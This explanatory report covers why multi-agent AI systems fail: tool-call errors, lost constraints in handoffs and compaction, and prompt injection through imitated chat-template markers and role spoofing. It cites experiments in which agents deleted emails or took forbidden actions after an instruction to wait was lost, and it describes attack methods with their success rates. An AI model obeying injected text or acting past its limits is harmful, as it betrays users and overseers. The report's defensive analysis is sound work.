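In most tests, the tools work properly. In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) took tasks with working tools and introduced one of five problems: documentation that no longer matched the tool, arguments that got lost or changed on the way, crashes and timeouts, results in an unexpected format, and sources that contradicted each other. Each of the 1,106 tasks still had at least one route to the right answer.

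The best of twelve models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3%. GPT-5.4 solved 45.3%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 42.5%, GLM-5.1 42.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 41.0%. A Gemini 3.1 Flash model and three from the Qwen family scored between 37% and 42%, followed by GPT-4o at 35.9%, MiniMax-M2.7 at 24.9% and Kimi-K2.6 at 21.2%. Stronger models have come out since. The models scored highest on odd formats, averaging 58%, and lowest on lost or altered arguments, averaging 26%.

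In the largest class of failure, 48.6% of the failed runs, the agent kept calling tools after the first error but never recovered. Another 26.7% ended because the agent gave up early or returned an invalid answer. After a first failed call, every model most often tried the same tool again.

Retrying makes sense after a timeout but is useless if the tool has renamed a field, so the agent first has to work out what went wrong. Tian and colleagues tested five models on 200 of the tasks and, after a failure, either gave the agent ten more rounds or told it briefly what was wrong with the tools. The extra rounds raised accuracy by 3.5 to 11.5 percentage points, and the explanation raised it by 25.5 to 35.5. Most of these agents could recover once they had a diagnosis. A payment tool can provide one by returning "the date is in the past" instead of just "error 400".

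### Thirty calls at 98%

Suppose a task needs 30 calls, each is right 98% of the time, errors are independent of one another, and nobody repairs them. The chance that a run contains no error is

$$0.98^{30} \approx 0.545$$

or about 55%. The result changes quickly with the accuracy of each call and the length of the task:

| Accuracy per call | 10 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 55% | 13% |
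| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

Longer tasks are harder in practice too. All twelve models that Tian and colleagues tested did worse on tasks with five or more tools than on tasks with three or fewer, although the difference was only one or two points for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Real errors are not independent, however, because some runs are harder than others. Suppose that 90% of the publisher's tasks are easy, with each call right 99.9% of the time, and the other 10% are hard, with each call right 80.9% of the time. The average is still 98%, but now about 87% of runs are free of error, because most of the errors fall in the few hard ones. Shan and colleagues' data show the same clustering, with about 27 calls per run and 7.9% of calls hallucinated. If the hallucinated calls had been spread at random over runs of equal length, only about 10% of runs would have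 been free of them, but the actual figure was 56%.

One wrong call can also make later calls wrong. Noorain and colleagues gave open-weight models chains of calls in which each result determined the next tool and its argument. Before each step, the researchers either corrected the history or left the model's own results in place. On chains of six, Llama-3.1-8B got 57.2% of its calls right with a corrected history and 17.9% with its own. For ALLaM-2-7B, the figures were 47.5% and 15.0%. Larger models made few mistakes on these simple tasks, and Qwen3.6-27B made none in 298 steps.

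Part of that drop comes from the scoring. After a chain had gone wrong, none of the 869 later calls counted as correct, because the right values depended on numbers hidden inside the tools, which the model could not recover. Noorain and colleagues therefore scored the calls again, giving credit when a model continued correctly from the value it had. By this measure, the two small models were only 15% and 32% less accurate after an error than before one, though both estimates are rough. Most of the damage came from correct steps applied to wrong data. The acting model does the same when it receives a record with the wrong amount, £10,400, and correctly pays that amount and enters it in the accounts.

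This kind of knock-on error doesn't change the 55% if the 98% was the accuracy of calls made with a correct history, because every call in an error-free run has a correct history. These errors only make the other 45% of runs worse.

Many errors don't stop the agent from solving the problem, though. Of the coding runs that solved their problem, 32.3% contained at least one hallucinated call. The agent got an error message and tried something else. When it recovered, doing so took a median of three steps and 22,400 tokens. Shan and colleagues also replayed the 79 flagged runs of Qwen3.8-27B and blocked the faulty calls before they ran. This cut the agent's time by 15.8%, but the agent solved 48 of the 79 problems either way.

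This kind of recovery is probably one reason models can do long tasks. In early 2025, according to Albayaydh and colleagues, models completed fewer than 10% of the tasks that take a skilled person more than about four hours. By November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, put the best public models' time horizon at up to 27 hours in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. A time horizon of 27 hours means that a model completes half of the tasks that take a person 27 hours.

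A coding agent can recover from a failed import because the import changes nothing and produces an error message. But a payment of the wrong amount returns "scheduled", as a correct one would. If 29 of the publisher's 30 calls are lookups and one is a payment, the payment deserves most of the checking.

### Succeeding every time

An average success rate doesn't show whether a model succeeds reliably at the same task. To measure this, researchers repeat each task and estimate the chance that all *k* trials succeed, often written pass^k. If a model completes a task with probability *p* and the trials are independent, this chance is *p*ᵏ. Calder Paper's invoices look much the same every month. If the acting model handles each one correctly 98% of the time, the chance of a year without a mistake is 0.98¹², or 78%.

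To estimate pass^k for a set of *N* tasks, a tester runs each task *n* times, where *n* is at least *k*, and counts its successes *cᵢ*. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of *k* trials that contain only successes, averaged over the tasks:

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\binom{c_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

For example, if a task succeeds in 9 of 10 trials, both trials succeed in 36 of the 45 possible pairs, so the estimate for *k* = 2 is 80%.

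Soni ran the main test once per task, with random sampling switched off. In a repeat with sampling on, QwQ-32B's rate of correct tool use went from 75.5% to 75.6% by the rule-based labels. A developer can't tell from these averages whether the model succeeded at the same tasks both times.

The difference matters to a company planning around failures. Suppose one model has a 90% chance of handling any given invoice correctly, while another always succeeds on 90% of invoices and always fails on the rest. Both average 90%, but pass^8 is 43% for the first model and 90% for the second. The company could find out which invoices the second model gets wrong, perhaps those in a foreign currency, and send them to a person, but it would have to check every invoice the first model handles.

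## What is lost when one model works from another's message?

Suppose Calder Paper tells the publisher it has changed banks. The publisher's rules forbid paying a new account until someone in finance has confirmed it by phone. The publisher has added a model that checks each invoice against the supplier's file. This model finds that nobody has phoned yet and writes, "Pay only after the bank details are confirmed." Another model condenses the day's notes into a briefing for the acting model, and the line becomes "Calder Paper, £12,480.00, due 15 January, bank details pending." The new line is accurate but omits the instruction to wait. The acting model treats "pending" as background and schedules the payment. If someone mistyped the new account number, the money goes to a stranger.

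The publisher in this story lost its safeguard when one model rewrote another's message, even though the checking model worked correctly and there was no attacker.

### Why the receiver cannot see what is missing

A handoff is a message that passes unfinished work from one model to another. The sender chooses what to include and shortens it, which keeps the receiver's context small. *KVMem* (2026), a paper on agents with very long histories, explains why the receiver can't recover what was left out. Two different histories can produce the same summary, and a model that has only the summary can't tell which one happened. For example, "bank details pending" could mean that payment is forbidden or that a clerk plans to tidy up the supplier's file. A longer summary makes such confusion rarer, but the sender still has to guess which details will matter later.

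The same thing can happen when a model works from a summary of its own context. When an agent's context gets too long, its software often replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that the summary is a new text in another voice, which can change what seems settled and how cautious the agent should be. An agent that doesn't know what the summary left out also has little reason to look for it.

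In an experiment from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b to review an inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told to. The agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions before its context was compacted into a summary. Afterwards it deleted emails in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction to wait. Restating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13, so its omission caused much of the problem but not all of it.

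Summaries lose some kinds of instructions more often than others. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 269 constraints that people had given coding agents in 44 real sessions. The summaries kept 81% of them. They lost only 6.2% of the feature requirements, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone, even though the summary prompt included an instruction to list constraints. An agent can often recover a feature requirement from the code it has already written, but it can't recover "Pay only after the bank details are confirmed" from a half-finished payment.

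In an earlier study, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) sorted the failures of seven systems into 14 kinds, in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results. Agents that withheld information accounted for only 0.85% of the failures, and agents that went ahead on a wrong assumption instead of asking accounted for 6.8%. The models date from around the time of GPT-4o. The small share for withheld information is also weak evidence that handoffs are safe, because a person reading a log will notice missing information more easily than a requirement that was passed on in milder words.

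Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied more than 2,500 runs with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent had private documents and worked for a different person or organisation. When agents delegated part of a task, they often dropped, narrowed or broadened its limits, such as price ceilings and approval requirements. The agents that received the work did little to compensate. The researchers found no case of an agent checking another agent's factual claim against a source. One agent reported that it had not reviewed an expert report "because not provided", but another agent, which it had never contacted, had the report.

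### When a requirement becomes a remark

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) reproduced this kind of failure under controlled conditions in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*. A reviewer model read the full policy for an office task and identified an unmet requirement, such as a missing security approval for sharing a document. Another model call turned the finding into a handoff message for an executor model. The executor received this message but not the policy, then chose from a short list of actions, some of which the policy forbade.

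The main comparison covered 1,296 runs on six model configurations. The reviewer had identified the requirement correctly in all of them, so any loss happened later. In the control runs, the handoff contained the requirement in full. In the others, the model that wrote the handoff had to compress the finding, fit it into an existing plan, or leave the question of approval to the next agent. These are some of the results:

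| How the handoff treated the requirement | Requirement weakened or lost | Executor chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Passed on in full | 0% | 0% |
| Compressed, keeping its fields | 27.8% | 0% |
| Fitted into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Surrounded by repeated claims of low risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Left for the next agent to settle | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Compressed over several steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |

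The 97.2% is 70 of 72 handoffs. It includes requirements that lost important parts as well as those the handoff turned into caveats.

Sun and colleagues distinguish "semantic availability", meaning the information is still there, from "operational preservation", meaning it still limits what the next agent may do. In one of their examples, the handoff mentioned the missing approval but described it as a formality that someone could complete afterwards. The executor acknowledged the gap and asked to send the document anyway. A check that only compared the handoff's topics with the reviewer's would have passed the handoff.

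A damaged handoff doesn't always lead to a forbidden action. Handoffs that had been compressed several times were more damaged than those that left the next agent to settle the question of approval, but fewer of the executors that received the compressed handoffs took forbidden actions. A company that monitored only final actions would therefore miss much of the damage.

The researchers then took 64 handoffs and ran each one twice, with and without repairs. Without repairs, the executor recognised in 6.2% of runs that something should stop it, and chose a forbidden action in 85.2%. The full repair restored the order to stop, the unmet condition, the person or team who could resolve it, and a safe alternative. Recognition rose to 99.2%, and forbidden actions fell to zero. Telling the executor to check for authorisation worked almost as well, reducing forbidden actions to 1.6%, but it didn't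 repair the handoff, so another model that received it without that instruction would face the same risk.

These rates depend heavily on the set-up. The tasks were synthetic, and the researchers told the executor to treat the handoff as authoritative and to stop for an explicit blocker but not for a caveat. Once the requirement had become a caveat in the handoff, an executor that followed these instructions was likely to go ahead, so the 85.2% partly measures instruction-following. The model also simulated the successive compressions within a single response, and the prompts varied the framing along with the number of steps, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of compression.

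Results varied widely between models too. DeepSeek-V4-Pro with thinking switched on chose a forbidden action in an average of 58.3% of runs across all conditions, including the controls, whereas GPT-5.4-mini never did. The experiment shows that models can stop treating a requirement as binding even when it remains visible. It gives little idea of how often this happens in a real accounts department.

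### A field name that never reached the programmer

Sometimes the sender has the detail the receiver needs but leaves it out. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could build AI agents for businesses. In its own test software, an orchestrator (a model that directs the work) interviewed a simulated business user and delegated the programming to a coding agent. The coding agent received only the orchestrator's written instructions and any files already in the workspace.

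Some of the finished programs had to read attached documents, which arrived in a field named `file_data`. The orchestrator's instructions included this name. In one build, however, the orchestrator, Claude Opus 4.8, described the document text to the coding agent only as "whatever is in the input". The coding agent wrote a program that looked for `content`, `data` or `b64`, so the program ran without reading the contract it was supposed to review.

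The researchers searched the code from 292 builds for this error. They found 29 builds in which the orchestrator had the field name but never passed it on, all of them among the 126 that had to handle attachments. The contract review task accounted for 24 of them, probably because its description had no separate section on the interface. On that task, builds with the error scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the rest.

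The strongest models, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, each passed the field on in all 18 of their attachment builds. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each lost it in four, Sonnet 4.6 in six, Haiku 4.5 in seven and GPT-OSS-120B in eight. Eighteen builds per model is a small sample, since a model that lost the field 10% of the time would still have about a 15% chance of passing it on every time. But the trend suggests that better models will make this kind of omission less often.

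A developer doesn't have to wait for that. When Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 worked in their makers' coding tools, where the same agent read the interface file and wrote the code, none of their programs failed to read attachments. Srivastava and colleagues plan to give the coding agent the specification as a file. The publisher can likewise give any model that writes payment code the definition of `pay_invoice` instead of another model's description of it.

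### Rules the sender has not worked out

Copying a file helps only when somebody already has the information in a usable form. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, studied knowledge that agents had to discover for themselves, using 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one game, the screen shows four lamps, two of which indicate how to set two dials. The player must also press two buttons in the right order within a time limit. The screen explains none of this. Each attempt, or life, earns up to five points. The layout changes between lives, so only the rules are worth passing on.

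Liu compared one agent that played eight lives and kept its whole history with a chain of eight agents that played one life each. Each agent in the chain left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. This was enough space, since a designer's note for each game stated all the rules within the limit, and every model averaged at least 4.6 points with these notes. All six models still learned less in the chain. By the eighth life, the chain had matched the single agent's score after 2.5 to 4.1 lives, depending on the model.

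Two further arrangements revealed where the knowledge went. These are the average scores of gpt-6.1-sol over the last four lives, on the ten games where it lost most:

| What the player of each life received | What the note's writer could read | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A 300-character note | The previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A 300-character note | The records of every life so far | 3.47 |
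| The records of every earlier life | No note | 4.29 |
| Its own full history, as a single agent | No note | 4.24 |

A new agent that received the full records did as well as the old one, so changing agents did not itself lower scores here. Letting the writer read the records recovered 1.82 of the 2.59 points the chain had lost, or 70%, without lengthening the note. For gpt-6-astra, it recovered 82%. Liu picked these games because the losses were large, so the usual effect is smaller. Over all 56 games, the same change raised gpt-6.1-sol's score from 3.77 to 4.16, compared with 4.41 for the single agent.

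This is because some rules become apparent only after several lives. An agent that has seen one life doesn't know which of its observations will matter, so it leaves out ones that the next agent could have combined with its own. Something similar could happen with invoices. If Calder Paper bills freight twice whenever an order runs over two months, the pattern isn't visible in any single invoice. A model that can read a year of invoices might find it, but a model that receives only last month's note may never do so.

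Better models seem to remove the problem of the missing field name, but they don't remove this loss. The chain lost almost nothing on games that gpt-6.1-sol solved within two lives, but about a point on games that took it at least five lives or that it never solved. Weaker models lost the most on games that were easy for the strongest ones. A better model therefore moves the loss to harder problems. The games are small and artificial, and the six models come from only two companies, so the size of the loss in ordinary work is unknown.

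Liu recommends keeping the raw records outside the context and writing each summary from them rather than from the previous summary. This takes more storage, and the model that writes the summary has to read more, but it doesn't lengthen the context of the model that receives the summary.

### A typed field for stop conditions

The publisher can protect the rule about bank details by taking it out of the prose. The checking model would fill in an object like this one, with the values chosen from fixed lists:

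```json
{
  "payment": "blocked",
  "until": "bank_details_confirmed",
  "resolved_by": "finance_manager",
  "meanwhile": "refer_to_person"
}
```

Sun and colleagues restored these four parts in their full repair. They also tried adding one part at a time to newly written handoffs. Without any addition, the executor chose a forbidden action in 81.2% of runs. Adding only the unmet condition, which is little less than "bank details pending" provides, lowered this to 73.4%. Adding only the order to stop lowered it to zero, partly because the researchers had told the executor to obey explicit blockers.

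The publisher can enforce this more firmly with ordinary code. Its program can copy the object unchanged from one message to the next, so that no model rewrites it, and refuse every call to `pay_invoice` while `payment` is "blocked". The acting model might still misunderstand the briefing, but that would no longer cause a payment. If the schema makes the field compulsory, the checking model cannot omit it either.

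The model can still fill in the field wrongly, since constrained decoding would allow "clear" as readily as "blocked". The field also doesn't specify what counts as confirmation, so a clerk might ring the number printed on the new invoice, which would prove very little. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a handoff left out the fact that an approval was not transferable, so the approval was applied to a copy of the original request. The publisher could add a field for that too, but only after somebody had thought of the problem. And once the finance manager has made the call, an authorized person or program has to change the value.

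A typed field also can't hold a rule that nobody has worked out. Liu asked gpt-6.1-sol to organise its notes as a ledger of what it had confirmed, ruled out and left open. At 300 characters, the ledger scored 1.57, compared with 1.65 for an ordinary note.

For general handoffs, fixed fields have no clear advantage over free text. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a coding agent at 181 points in its work and had another agent take over. With only the files, a Qwen3.6-27B successor needed a median of 99 recorded actions and tool results to finish its attempt. It needed 55 with structured notes, 53 with a free summary and 41 with the full log. The share of problems solved changed less, from 46.4% with only the files to between 50.8% and 52.5% with the notes, summary or log. Unlike the prompts in Sun and colleagues' experiment, these prompts told successors to treat the handoff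 as evidence and check it against the files. That is good advice when the receiver has something to check against, but the acting model has no access to finance's phone records, so it needs the field for the bank details.

### When splitting the work helps

One model could do the whole job and keep everything in its context, which would avoid the risk of losing information in a handoff, but models tend to make more mistakes as their context grows. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) weighs these two risks against each other.

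Suppose a task has *L* steps and succeeds only if every step does. Let *ε*(*c*) be the chance that a step fails when the context holds *c* tokens. Chances of success multiply, so it is easier to add up their logarithms and define the cost of a step as

$$g(c) = -\ln\bigl(1-\varepsilon(c)\bigr)$$

For small chances of failure, this is close to the chance itself. Assume that it rises by *λ* for each extra token. The task description takes up *c*₀ tokens and each step adds *k* more, so a single agent has *c*₀ + *kt* tokens in its context at step *t*.

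Now suppose a new agent does each step, starting from the task description and a summary of *s* tokens. After the first step, each agent has *c*₀ + *s* + *k* tokens in its context, however long the task is. At step *t*, the single agent's extra cost is therefore *λ*(*k*(*t* − 1) − *s*). Each of the *L* − 1 handoffs adds a cost *h* for what the summary loses. Adding up the single agent's extra cost from step 2 onwards and subtracting the handoffs gives the advantage of splitting:

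$$D(L) = (L-1)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda k L - \lambda s - h\right)$$

Splitting helps when this is positive, which means

$$L > \frac{2(h+\lambda s)}{\lambda k}$$

Anchan and Sen illustrate this with an agent that works through a ledger of transactions. Each transaction adds 400 tokens, each summary has 300, *λ* is 0.000005 and *h* is 0.02, or about a 2% chance of failure per handoff. The threshold is then 2 × 0.0215 / 0.002 = 21.5, so splitting helps from 22 transactions onwards. If a longer context caused no extra errors, *λ* would be zero and every handoff would only make failure more likely, however long the ledger.

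A new agent for every transaction is usually too many. If each agent handles *m* steps of a long task, the part of the average cost per step that depends on *m* is roughly *λkm*/2 for the growing context plus *h*/*m* for the handoffs. The total is smallest when

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{2h}{\lambda k}}$$

which is about 4.5 transactions in this example.

Anchan and Sen tested the model with gpt-oss-20b on 100 ledgers of each length, comparing a single agent with a chain in which a new agent took over every five transactions. The table shows how often the final balance was exactly right:

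| Transactions | Single agent | New agent every five |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

They measured the two disadvantages separately and calculated that splitting should start to help at ten transactions. For a related measure that left out percentage fees, their predicted success rates were within nine percentage points of the results. But they tested no ledger shorter than 20 transactions, so they didn't observe the point where the better choice changes. They also settled the details of the analysis after finishing all the runs, which makes this a weaker test than a forecast made in advance. The model is small, and most of the important information in a ledger is easy to write down. The handoff notes had to contain the balance, the open holds and the last twelve transactions. A task like Liu's games, where nobody knows yet what belongs in the note,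 would have a much higher *h*.

The publisher's 200 month-end invoices are an easier case. Most don't depend on one another, so the acting model can start each one with an empty context, without needing a summary of the previous one. Anchan and Sen note that a single agent that clears its context between independent tasks gets the same benefit as a team.

A single invoice takes only a few steps, too few for splitting to improve accuracy by this calculation. The publisher still separates the reader model from the acting model, to keep strangers' emails away from the model that can pay, and accepts some handoff loss in return. An average such as *h* also doesn't show how serious a particular loss is. If one briefing in a thousand omits the rule about bank details, *h* will hardly change, but that omission could lead the acting model to send £12,480 to the wrong account.

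## How does a model tell who wrote the text it reads?

The acting model receives the publisher's payment rules and the note from Calder Paper's invoice in the same context. If the note asks for payment to a new bank account, the model should treat this as a supplier's request and not as an order from the publisher. The publisher's software can tell the rules from the note because it assembled the context, but the model gets only a sequence of tokens and has to infer who wrote what.

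### From labelled messages to one sequence

An application sends the model a list of messages, each with a role and some content. A chat template, the model's set of formatting rules, joins them into one sequence. A typical template starts each message with an opening marker and a word for the role, adds the content, and ends with a closing marker. The template then opens one more message in the assistant role, and the model writes the rest.

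If the publisher's program delivers the invoice record as a tool result, the sequence looks roughly like this:

| Part of the sequence | Kind of token | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | Reserved | Chat template |
| The role word "system" | Ordinary | Chat template |
| Payment rules and the definition of `pay_invoice` | Ordinary | Publisher |
| Closing marker | Reserved | Chat template |
| Opening marker | Reserved | Chat template |
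| The role word "tool" | Ordinary | Chat template |
| The invoice record, including the note | Ordinary | Reader model, from the supplier's email |
| Closing marker | Reserved | Chat template |
| Opening marker | Reserved | Chat template |
| The role word "assistant" | Ordinary | Chat template |

The table leaves out the request to process the invoice and the model's own call for the record, which come after the system message.

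Every token has a number in the model's vocabulary. The numbers for the markers are reserved, so they should enter the sequence only through the template. But each marker also has a written form, which anyone can type into an email. The tokenizer, the program that converts text into tokens, should turn the typed copy into several ordinary tokens. The copy then looks the same on a screen as the real marker but has different numbers.

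A model can therefore tell who wrote a piece of text by going back to the most recent reserved opening marker and reading the role word after it. For the note, that word is "tool", whatever the note contains. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that a transformer, the type of network behind these models, needs only two layers to follow this rule. Large models have dozens of layers, so they could easily follow it.

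### Whose instructions prevail

Roles matter because developers train models to obey some of them over others. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed this in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). In the models of the time, a stranger's text could override the developer's, so they compared those models to a computer that runs every program with full privileges. They ranked system messages first, user messages second and tool results last. To teach GPT-3.5 Turbo this ranking, they planted conflicting instructions in lower-ranking text and trained the model to answer as if those instructions were absent. They also trained it to follow compatible requests, such as a user asking for a reply in Spanish, so that it would not learn to ignore users.

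OpenAI later added a developer role between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the resulting rule formally. Let *B*₀ be all possible responses, and let *C*ᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions of role *i*, counting down from the highest rank. At each rank,

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if at least one response satisfies both} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

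Suppose the publisher's system message allows payments only to the account on file. No response can satisfy both that rule and the note's request for a new account, so the model ignores the request. It can still quote order 7731 if the note asks for that. But if the publisher's rules don't mention bank accounts, paying the new account doesn't break them, so this formula would allow it. OpenAI's behaviour rules address this by giving tool output no authority by default. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) addresses it by also counting an instruction as a conflict if it goes beyond what higher-ranking parties have authorised.

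Training can make models follow the hierarchy more reliably. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini against a second model that kept generating new conflicting messages. GPT-5-Mini's average robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 benchmarks, and its robustness against people who adapted their attacks to it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%.

The hierarchy works only if the model attributes each instruction correctly. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* defines an instruction's rank as the rank of the message that contains it. A model that mistakes Calder Paper's note for a user message could apply the hierarchy correctly and still pay the wrong account. Under OpenAI's rules, a later instruction replaces an earlier one of the same rank, so the note could override the user's real request. The application can also make this mistake. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found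 that agent software sometimes passes text from a tool result to another model as a user message.

### Attribution by style

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that the wording of a message has a large effect on which role a model attributes it to, so models do not rely only on reserved markers. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally for each token) as input. To train the probes, they put identical passages of web text into each of five roles: system, user, tool, assistant and the model's own reasoning. Since the passages were the same, the probes could learn only how the role labels changed the activations.

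The researchers then took users' messages from 200 real conversations and relabelled them as tool results. In all four open-weight models they tested, the probes still assigned this text to the user role with an average probability of 76% to 88%. The probability for the tool role never exceeded 20%. In a separate conversation about gardening, the probes classed passages in the style of a model's reasoning as reasoning with a probability of 85% under the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when everything was labelled as user text.

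The model's behaviour changed along with these misattributions. In 1,000 trials, Ye and colleagues hid the same request to upload a private file in web pages, varying the text around it. The model complied in 2% of trials in the group where the request registered least as user text, and in 70% where it registered most. This is not conclusive, because the surrounding text might have influenced the model in other ways too, but a different experiment gives stronger evidence that style matters. The researchers wrote fake reasoning in a model's own style to justify harmful requests, and the attack succeeded 61% of the time. When they reworded the same arguments to remove that style, it succeeded 10% of the time.

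Tokens also registered less as system text the later they came in the context, even with system labels around them. If the acting model works the same way, the last rule in a long list of payment rules may carry less weight than the first.

### Imitating the structure of a message

An attacker can also imitate the markers that separate messages. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) tested this on two benchmarks that plant an attacker's task in a tool result. Imitating the chat template raised the average attack success rate across six open-weight models from 5.18% to 32.05% on AgentDojo, which simulates work with tools such as banking and travel booking. On InjecAgent, which mainly checks whether the model calls the attacker's tool, the average rose from 15.13% to 45.90%. The effect varied widely between models. On InjecAgent, the rate rose from 0% to 57.3% for GLM-4.5, but from 16.5%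 to 17.7% for Grok-2, whose template has only light separators between roles. The method also worked on closed models whose templates are secret.

In an October 2026 paper, Edelman and colleagues use the term "role spoofing" for text that impersonates the user in this way. They distinguish content cues, such as meaning and style, from structural cues, such as markers and role words. To find out which cues models use, they gave each model a conversation and asked whether the message containing a short snippet from it was a tool result.

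In one version of the test, the researchers merged several real messages into one without markers, so the text sounded like a user in one place and a tool in another. In the other, they filled every message with random web text, which gives no clue about its author, and added fake markers. Gemini 3.6 Flash was almost never wrong about misleading content but failed when the markers were fake. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content than with fake markers. The results depended on how the researchers worded the question, so they are better evidence that models use a mixture of cues than of how the models rank. They also suggest that Ye and colleagues overstated their conclusion that style generally overrides structure.

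### Injected text compared with real requests

An attack combines both kinds of cue. Edelman and colleagues put imitation markers and a made-up continuation of the conversation into tool results in AgentDojo's office tasks. Some of the attacker's tasks were so obviously malicious that models often refused them even when the user asked. The researchers therefore measured how often each model carried out the same tasks for a real user, and divided the rate for injected text by the rate for real requests:

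| Model | Carried out for a real user | Carried out when injected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 103.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63.1% |

A ratio near 100% means a model gave injected text about as much authority as the user's own words. Many attacks can still fail at that ratio, and GPT-5.4 carried out fewer than half of the injected tasks. The 103.6% for Claude Opus 5 is within the margin of error, so it is not evidence that the model follows attackers more readily than users.

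In a second test, the attacker's tasks came from the same pool as the user's, so most were things a user might want, such as forwarding an email. Five of six models carried out at least 98.5% of the injected tasks, and the sixth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, carried out 72.5%. This test is closer to the publisher's situation, because the acting model is meant to pay suppliers.

AgentDojo normally formats tool results as YAML and escapes certain characters, for example by writing a line break as two visible characters. The researchers removed this step to favor the attacker, so the injected text arrived exactly as written, although the tokenizer still split the copied markers into ordinary tokens.

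They also tested two models under stricter conditions. With the normal YAML format, GPT-5.4's ratio was 86.6%, but the attack did not succeed on Claude Opus 5. With JSON in which quotation marks and line breaks were escaped, the ratios were 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Claude Opus 5. The publisher's record is in JSON, so the format would probably give little protection if the reader model copied such a note in full.

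### Why training against one cue can leave the other

Several rules for attribution work equally well on normal conversations. Edelman and colleagues write out two of them for a small network. The first uses content. Suppose a token *x* has probability *D*ᵤ(*x*) in user messages and *D*ₜ(*x*) in tool results. Its score is

$$\ell(x) = \ln\frac{D_u(x)}{D_t(x)}$$

A token scores about +1.6 if it is five times as common in user messages as in tool results, and about −1.6 if the reverse is true. The rule takes a weighted average of the scores of nearby tokens and attributes the message to the user if the result is positive. An attacker can therefore control the score by choosing which words to use.

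The second rule finds the latest role word that follows an opening marker. A number *η* sets how much an imitation marker counts, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a real one). The rule gives the right answer for every conversation up to a fixed length when *η* is 0, but an imitation can make it give the wrong answer when *η* is 1. If a conversation contains no imitation markers, every value of *η* produces the same output, so training on such conversations does not favor 0 over any other value.

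The researchers then trained small networks in stages that resemble the training of a real model. After training on correctly labelled conversations, the networks relied on content. They were nearly perfect on normal data and ignored imitation markers, but misleading content caused errors. The next stage included messages whose style didn't match their role. The networks learned to resist misleading content but began to accept imitation markers. An attack that combined misleading content with imitation markers worked both before and after this stage.

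The same thing happened with a much larger model, Qwen3.5-27B. The researchers trained one copy against misleading content and another against imitation markers, then tested both on attacks that were not in the training data. The table shows how often each version attributed the text correctly:

| Test | Original model | Trained against misleading content | Trained against imitation markers |
|---|---|---|---|
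| Normal conversations | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitations of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Other imitation markers | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

A developer could train a model against both attacks, and the researchers accept that future models may resist them. But resisting known attacks does not show that a model has learned the correct rule, because another wrong rule might fit the new training examples just as well.

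### Comparing the true role with the perceived one

The application has the true role of each message, so it could detect spoofing if it also had the role the model assigns and compared the two. Edelman and colleagues first tried asking the model who had sent each passage, which caught every successful injection in their test. But when the injected text also contained an instruction about how to answer such questions, detection fell to 0% for Gemma 4 31B and 25% for Qwen3.5-27B.

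They then trained linear probes on the models' activations to estimate whether each token belongs to a tool result. The training conversations had real markers and roles, but their messages consisted of random tokens, so the probes could not use content to identify the role. The software applies the probe to everything that came from a tool and raises an alarm if even one token looks strongly like part of another role, so an attacker can't hide an injection by surrounding it with harmless text. The probes still caught every injection in the test with the instruction that defeated the direct question.

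In a broader comparison, the probes could catch more than 99% of injections without flagging any clean sample. They did better than both probes trained on actual injections and probes based on the method of Ye and colleagues, which used single messages instead of whole conversations. The comparison counted only injections that had misled the model at least once in eight attempts, since the others did no harm.

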